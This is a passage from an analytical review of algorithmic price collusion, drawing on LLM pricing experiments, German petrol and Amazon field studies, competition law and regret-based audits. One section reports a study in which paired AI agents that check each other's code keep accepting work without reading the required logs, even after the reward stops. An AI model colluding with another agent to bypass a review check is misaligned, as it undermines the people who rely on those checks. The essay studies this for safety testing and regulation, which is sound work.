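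They also tested language models without training them, showing each model its own last 30 rounds. When the prompt left out the rival's price, the index was higher with a permanent partner than with one that changed every round, by 0.38 for Qwen-2.5 7B and 0.55 for the 14B version. But the 7B model with a permanent partner scored less than 0.5, and random prices would have scored 0.38. Most of the gap came from lower prices among agents with changing partners, so it is weak evidence about what pushes prices up.

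Two other models charged high prices whether their partners were permanent or changing. Mistral 7B scored about 0.97 in both cases, and OLMo-2 7B about 0.84. Prices that hardly depend on the partner look more like a product of earlier training or the prompt than a strategy. Mistral scored only 0.18 in Lee and Park's two-seller market, which again shows how strongly the set-up affects the result.

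### Coordination that outlasts its reward

A strategic agent should stop coordinating once it no longer benefits from doing so. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested this with pairs of agents that checked each other's programming work instead of setting prices. They were required to read the complete log of how a partner had done the work before accepting it, but the log was always too long for the messages they could send. Accepting the work anyway usually earned a reward. After each pair had started accepting work without reading the full log, Cahyono saved the pair's history and replayed it with one thing changed.

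| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with an unexplained penalty for breaking the rule | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures show how often both agents still accepted the work. Pairs that had never received a reward never both accepted it. The reward started the behaviour, and the written record kept it going. In a small follow-up with GPT-6-Luna, agents that remembered only their last five rounds gradually stopped accepting the work as the rewarded rounds dropped out of their record.

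This seems to be a limit of agents that use their own past as a guide, though it differs somewhat from the problem sellers face. Each agent earned points when its own verdict was correct, so accepting good work earned points whatever its partner did, and no agent gave up a gain from undercutting. Once the full log fitted into a message, the agents rejected faulty work almost every time, so they had not stopped checking altogether.

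Cahyono tried the same method on pricing, with five pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents in the standard market, but could not get a usable test. New agents opened above the monopoly price, near the maximum mentioned in the prompt, rather than at competitive prices. Replacing one of two coordinating sellers therefore broke up the arrangement by raising prices.

### A real threat or an untested fear

These agents may share several limits with simpler learners. They often stop experimenting early, as the settled Claude and Gemini sellers did. Copies of one model can start at exactly the same price and adjust it in similar ways, much like two copies of a deterministic learning program. When agents follow their rivals' prices, their prices can drift together, and a written record can lead an agent to repeat a choice after the reason for it has gone.

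Evidence also suggests that the agents priced strategically. Prices fell when agents could not see their rivals or were told to ignore the future. Fish and colleagues found that their agents responded to a rival's low price with several rounds of low prices, and that notes about price wars made the agents charge more.

Keeping prices high for fear of a price war is strategic coordination only if the rival would retaliate hard enough to make a price cut unprofitable. Otherwise, the agent is acting on a false belief that it never tests, because it never cuts its price. Planting a sentence about price wars in an agent's notes shows that the fear affects its price, but not that the fear is justified.

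Lee's figures suggest that high prices sometimes don't depend on the threat of a price war. After the first 30 rounds, Claude sellers lowered their price in the round after a new undercut only 18% of the time. DeepSeek sellers mentioned price wars in 53% of their notes and Claude sellers in 4%, yet Claude's markets had the higher prices. But these undercuts could be as small as a cent, and a large one might have brought a stronger response.

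Bichler and colleagues tested the threat more directly in a match between a language model and a fast learning program that stayed one or two price steps below it. The language model kept its high price for about 200 rounds, and the other program earned 71% of their combined profit over 300 rounds. A capable rival could therefore exploit this agent for a long time, but the result does not show how two language models would respond to each other.

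None of these experiments shows whether two language models that have settled on high prices do so because of their limits or as a strategy. Researchers can't calculate the best reply to a language model as exactly as they can for a Q-learner with 225 situations, because a language model's next price depends on a long record and free text, and can vary even when the text is the same. They could rewind a settled run, as Fish and colleagues did, then force price cuts of different sizes and lengths, repeating each one many times. They could also train a new rival against the agent to search for profitable plans that nobody had thought to test.

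## Evidence from real markets, and what rules and safety tests should look for

Researchers cannot rerun a real market with one seller forced to cut its price, so they have to study pricing software through the prices that firms charged, often without knowing which firms used the software or how it worked. Two large studies, one of petrol stations and one of online sellers, still found that such software can raise prices.

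### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public database. In 2017, pricing software that vendors described as artificial intelligence became widely available to them. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used every station's prices from 2016 to 2018 to study how margins (the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale price) changed.

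The researchers had no list of stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed suddenly within four weeks. About 30% of stations qualified, and more than half of the changes fell in the spring or summer of 2017.

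Stations that adopt software may differ in other ways, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. When a head office helps its stations install software, conditions at any one station are probably not the reason.

| Who adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| All adopters | Up 0.8 cents per litre (9%) |
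| Stations with no rival in their postcode | No significant change |
| Stations with rivals | Up 0.9 cents (11%) |
| One station in a two-station market | No significant change in the market |
| Both stations in a two-station market | Up 3.2 cents (38%) in the market |

These figures changed between versions. The often-quoted 28% in the last row comes from Assad's 2020 draft. In an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarized the version that a journal accepted. That version used four signs of adoption, classified about 20% of stations as adopters, and put the average increase at 15%. Where all the stations in a market of two or three adopted, margins rose by almost 40%. The article that Assad and colleagues published in 2024 found the same main pattern, with margins in these small markets rising only if every station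 adopted.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the 2021 draft, both stations adopted in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station markets, and the standard error is consistent with an increase from about 10% to 66%.

Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) object in *Beyond Human Intervention* that field studies like this can't distinguish a better pricing model from a collusive strategy. The comparison with isolated stations partly addresses this objection, since better forecasts of demand or wholesale costs should have helped those stations too. The comparison is good evidence that the software changed how stations competed, but it doesn't identify the mechanism.

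Assad and colleagues think the programs learned that undercutting doesn't pay. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the programs. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

The delay fits some kind of learning, but probably not the kind in the 2020 simulations. A station that changed its price every hour would make 8,760 changes in a year, while the Q-learners in those simulations usually needed at least 400,000 rounds. Vendors say they train their software on past data first, which could shorten the process. But a fixed rule that matches every price cut would produce the same responses without learning. The researchers do not know which programs the stations used, whether rivals had the same vendor, or how often staff overrode the software.

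### Repricing on Amazon

More is known about the software in Musolff's study of online sellers, *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*. Most of these repricing tools follow simple rules. A seller sets a minimum price and how much to undercut by, and the tool undercuts the cheapest relevant rival until it reaches the minimum.

At first this helped buyers. Sellers that started using such tools lowered their prices by 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%. Repricing companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage rivals to raise theirs. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, a resetting strategy eventually raised both rivals' prices and market prices by 11.4%. A market that went through both changes would end up with almost the same price as before.

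Resetting works partly because the rivals' tools are simple. A tool that always undercuts the cheapest rival by one cent also raises its price when that rival does. Neither tool has to learn anything, but somebody designed the reset to escape a price war, so the high prices come from a human strategy combined with a simple rule. Musolff's model predicts that the average price over a cycle will be the monopoly price and that cycles could become much more common. Cycles were still rare in the data, even among products with at least one seller that used a repricing tool.

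MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that a single firm with a superior pricing algorithm can start a price rise in a competitive market without any collusion.

### Why price records rarely show the cause

A seller that responds to a rival's price cut with its own may be punishing the rival, following a matching rule or just competing. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review*, suggests checking whether the seller sacrificed profit to respond. A seller that cuts its price only as far as its immediate profit justifies is behaving as any competitor would. Only a deeper cut, which reduces immediate profit, is strong evidence that the seller is trying to punish the rival.

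In the standard two-seller market, suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.925 and one then drops to 1.66. The other seller would now make the most immediate profit by charging about 1.55. So its fall from 1.925 to 1.55 looks like retaliation on a price chart, even if it is only maximizing immediate profit. To tell the difference, an investigator has to know the seller's costs and how its customers respond to prices. Even a price well below 1.55 could be a mistake by a program with a poor estimate of demand.

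Simultaneous price rises are just as ambiguous, because they can come from a cost increase, a shared vendor, price experiments that coincide, or a strategy of following the leader. Most of the tests that separated these causes in simulations required retraining the programs or pairing them with a new rival, which an outsider with only price records cannot do.

### Why the cause matters in law

Most competition law forbids agreements between competitors, not high prices. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts usually look for evidence that the firms communicated. Dorner cites two American judges to explain this focus on agreement. Richard Posner wrote that the section forbids sellers from agreeing not to compete but does not require them to compete. Stephen Breyer wrote that setting prices by anticipating competitors'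 reactions is undesirable, but that a court could hardly order a firm to ignore those reactions.

Breyer's practical objection applies less well to limited learners. Many of them already ignore their rivals' reactions, and a court could order a firm to change its program, for example by making it experiment more. But a firm whose program settled on a high price by mistake has not made an agreement with anyone, so there is usually no violation for a court to remedy. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that independently adopts pricing software would not break competition law in most jurisdictions.

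The main American cases concern shared software. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that landlords used it to share confidential data and align their rents. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would stop the software from using competitors' current private data to set rents. But using the same program is not enough to prove a violation. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Las Vegas hotel guests, finding that the hotels' separate licences for the same pricing software did not restrain competition.

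States and cities have added their own rules. San Francisco banned automated rent-setting in 2024. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others into adopting its prices. New York passed a law in 2025 against software that coordinates rents among landlords. Neither state law would normally cover two sellers that each run their own program on their own data, as in most of the simulations.

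The European Union and Britain also forbid "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement, but each firm may still adapt independently to what its rivals do. British authorities have punished a cartel of online poster sellers who, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), used simple pricing algorithms to coordinate their prices on Amazon. That case was easier because people had made the agreement and the programs only carried it out.

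Clark and Ershov report that in 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested two possible changes to the law if evidence of collusion by algorithms grew. Firms accused of an infringement might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it, and the law might also cover the companies that supply the software.

### Auditing regret instead of intent

Regulators could also ignore intent and check whether a seller is competing. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* proposed such an audit in 2024, and *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) extended it to sellers that never charge some prices. The four-step audit measures internal regret, the gain a seller missed by not swapping one price for another.

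1. The seller hands over its price and sales for each round, along with the probability with which its program chose each price.
2. The auditor estimates what other prices would have sold. If the program charged a price with a probability of 5%, each sale at that price counts 20 times, to make up for the rounds without an observation. For a price the program never charged, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the data allow, which are the sales at the next cheaper price it did charge.
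3. For each price, the auditor finds the replacement that would have raised profit the most, and adds up the missed gains.
4. The auditor repeats the calculation for every plausible unit cost and compares the lowest result with a threshold.

The audit's result doesn't depend on why the seller charged too much. In the two-price game, a seller that always charges H has the same regret whether it does so to avoid retaliation or because it has never tried L. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, therefore expects the audit to catch both programs that make statistical mistakes and programs that learn to retaliate. The audit should also catch a seller that prices strategically against a low-regret learner, as in the model by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, but clear the learner.

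Because of the second step, a seller also has to keep collecting evidence about other prices to pass. If it never tries a lower price, the auditor assumes that this price would have sold as much as possible, so the seller will probably fail. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* describes how to modify low-regret programs to collect this evidence with little loss in performance.

The audit makes three known kinds of error. The first is passing a seller with high prices when the auditor doesn't know the seller's costs. Hartline and colleagues tested this with two Q-learners without memory, whose costs were 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, while the most profitable competitive outcome was 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, so it would have failed at a threshold of 0.006. But if the auditor considered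 a cost of 0.3 plausible, the estimate fell to 0.003 and the seller passed. Investigating actual costs is the remedy, but it makes the audit less simple.

The audit can also fail sellers that have done nothing to raise prices. A seller that isn't trying to maximize profit has high regret, and a seller that charges too little may have high regret too. Hartline and colleagues think this matters little because firms buy pricing software to make money. But many programs in this field are meant to maximize profit and do it badly. A regulator might reasonably require a firm to fix such a program, but should hesitate to punish the firm as a cartel member.

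The third difficulty is that the audit can need a lot of data. Suppose a seller chooses among ten prices up to 1, charges each equally often, and has to show a regret below 0.05 with 95% confidence. The researchers' formula requires about 80 million rounds for that guarantee. This is a worst-case bound, and their own simulation used only a million rounds. But they accept that the audit is best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

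Other proposed rules would try to stop algorithms from exchanging information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that a complete ban would also prohibit good learners. In their simplest example, one action is best in the first half of a game and another in the second half. No fixed action earns more than 0 on average, but a learner with low internal regret earns at least 0.25 because it adapts to what it observes. They prove that learners facing each other also pick up valuable information in some games, even if each sees only its own payoffs.

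The paper's proof relies on specially constructed games, so it doesn't show that every ban would harm a real market. The paper also describes the California and New York laws as bans on algorithms, but those laws are narrower. Still, the result is a good reason to target shared confidential data and harmful outcomes instead of every way one program's prices can inform another.

### Whether only capable agents are dangerous

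One reason to worry mainly about capable agents is that collusion is difficult. Dorner argued in 2021 that programs would need to understand one another, communicate and make credible commitments to collude, and that real markets are much more complicated than the simulations. On this view, it was too early to change the law for self-learning programs, but legislation might already be needed for competitors that share one pricing algorithm.

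Capable agents could also be harder to stop. A limited learner loses money to any rival that discovers its mistake, but an agent with a credible threat can make undercutting unprofitable. A capable agent might also adapt when the rules change. In experiments by Grondin and colleagues, Q-learners with different settings rarely all earned high profits. High profits were more robust to such differences when the agents also learned to model their rivals.

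*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the 2025 survey by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, argues that simpler systems deserve serious attention because systems that are harmless individually can acquire new goals or capabilities in combination, and systems that adapt to each other can create dangerous feedback. If so, a safety test that checks agents one at a time for bad intentions or planning skill could pass every member of a harmful group.

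The simulations support Hammond and colleagues on this point, because two copies of a simple learning rule can settle on a high price together even though neither has a concept of a rival. Dorner's list of required abilities therefore covers strategic collusion but not every route to the same harm. However, no field study has yet traced high prices to a learner's limits. The clearest field evidence about simple programs comes from Amazon, where people designed the price resets.

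Safety testers should therefore run agents in the same combinations, and for as long, as people will use them, and measure the harm to outsiders directly. Outside markets, a regret audit isn't enough. If two agents that check each other's work are both rewarded for agreeing, neither could earn more by rejecting the other's bad work, so the audit would find no regret. A tester could plant known faults and count how many the agents accept, then repeat the test with new partners and without the agents' memory to find out what sustains the behaviour.

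### Remedies for limits and for strategies

A remedy that works on one cause can do nothing for the other, or make it worse.

| Remedy | If a limit keeps prices high | If a strategy keeps prices high |
|---|---|---|
| Tell sellers what their other prices would have earned | Corrects false estimates | Patient sellers may still coordinate |
| Show sellers their rivals' prices | Corrects demand models that omit rivals | Makes price cuts easier to punish |
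| Require lasting, independent price experiments | Separates the effects of the sellers' prices | Has little effect unless experiments are frequent |
| Use different programs | Stops copies from moving in step | Capable sellers may adapt to each other |
| Change the pairings | Breaks up patterns that depend on one partner | A general strategy may survive |
| Monitor sellers and penalize coordination | Works only if the firm or program responds to the penalty | Makes coordination less profitable |

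The second row contains the clearest conflict. Light and Wang's sellers reached the competitive price when they could see all their rivals' prices, but Bichler and colleagues' language models charged less when they could not see the rival's price. Germany's public database helps drivers find cheap petrol, but Clark and Ershov point out that it also lets pricing software monitor rivals perfectly. Feedback about how a seller's own untried prices would have performed carries less of this risk, because a platform could provide it without identifying who charged what.

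Experiments are a dependable remedy only if they continue. Continuing them cost sellers in Wu and Zeevi's market less than 2% of their profit. More of den Boer and colleagues' sellers learned to punish price cuts when exploration faded more slowly. A constant exploration rate of 5% or 10% would not have ruled out those punishments either, because win-stay, lose-shift was still an equilibrium at such rates.

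Variety among programs helps against accidental symmetry, and regulators could encourage it by examining vendors that serve several competitors. It is less reliable against capable agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two language models of different sizes raised prices almost as much as two of the same size. Changing the pairings is practical for agents that check each other's work, because an operator can assign new partners, but nobody can re-pair two petrol stations on the same road.

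Penalties work best when the party being penalised understands them. An unexplained penalty hardly changed the behaviour of two of Cahyono's three models. A fine on the firm could still work because its staff can replace the program, but they need to know what to change. For example, removing the program's memory so that it cannot retaliate may stop a strategy like the one in Dou and colleagues' quiet market, but could make over-pruning worse in a noisy one.
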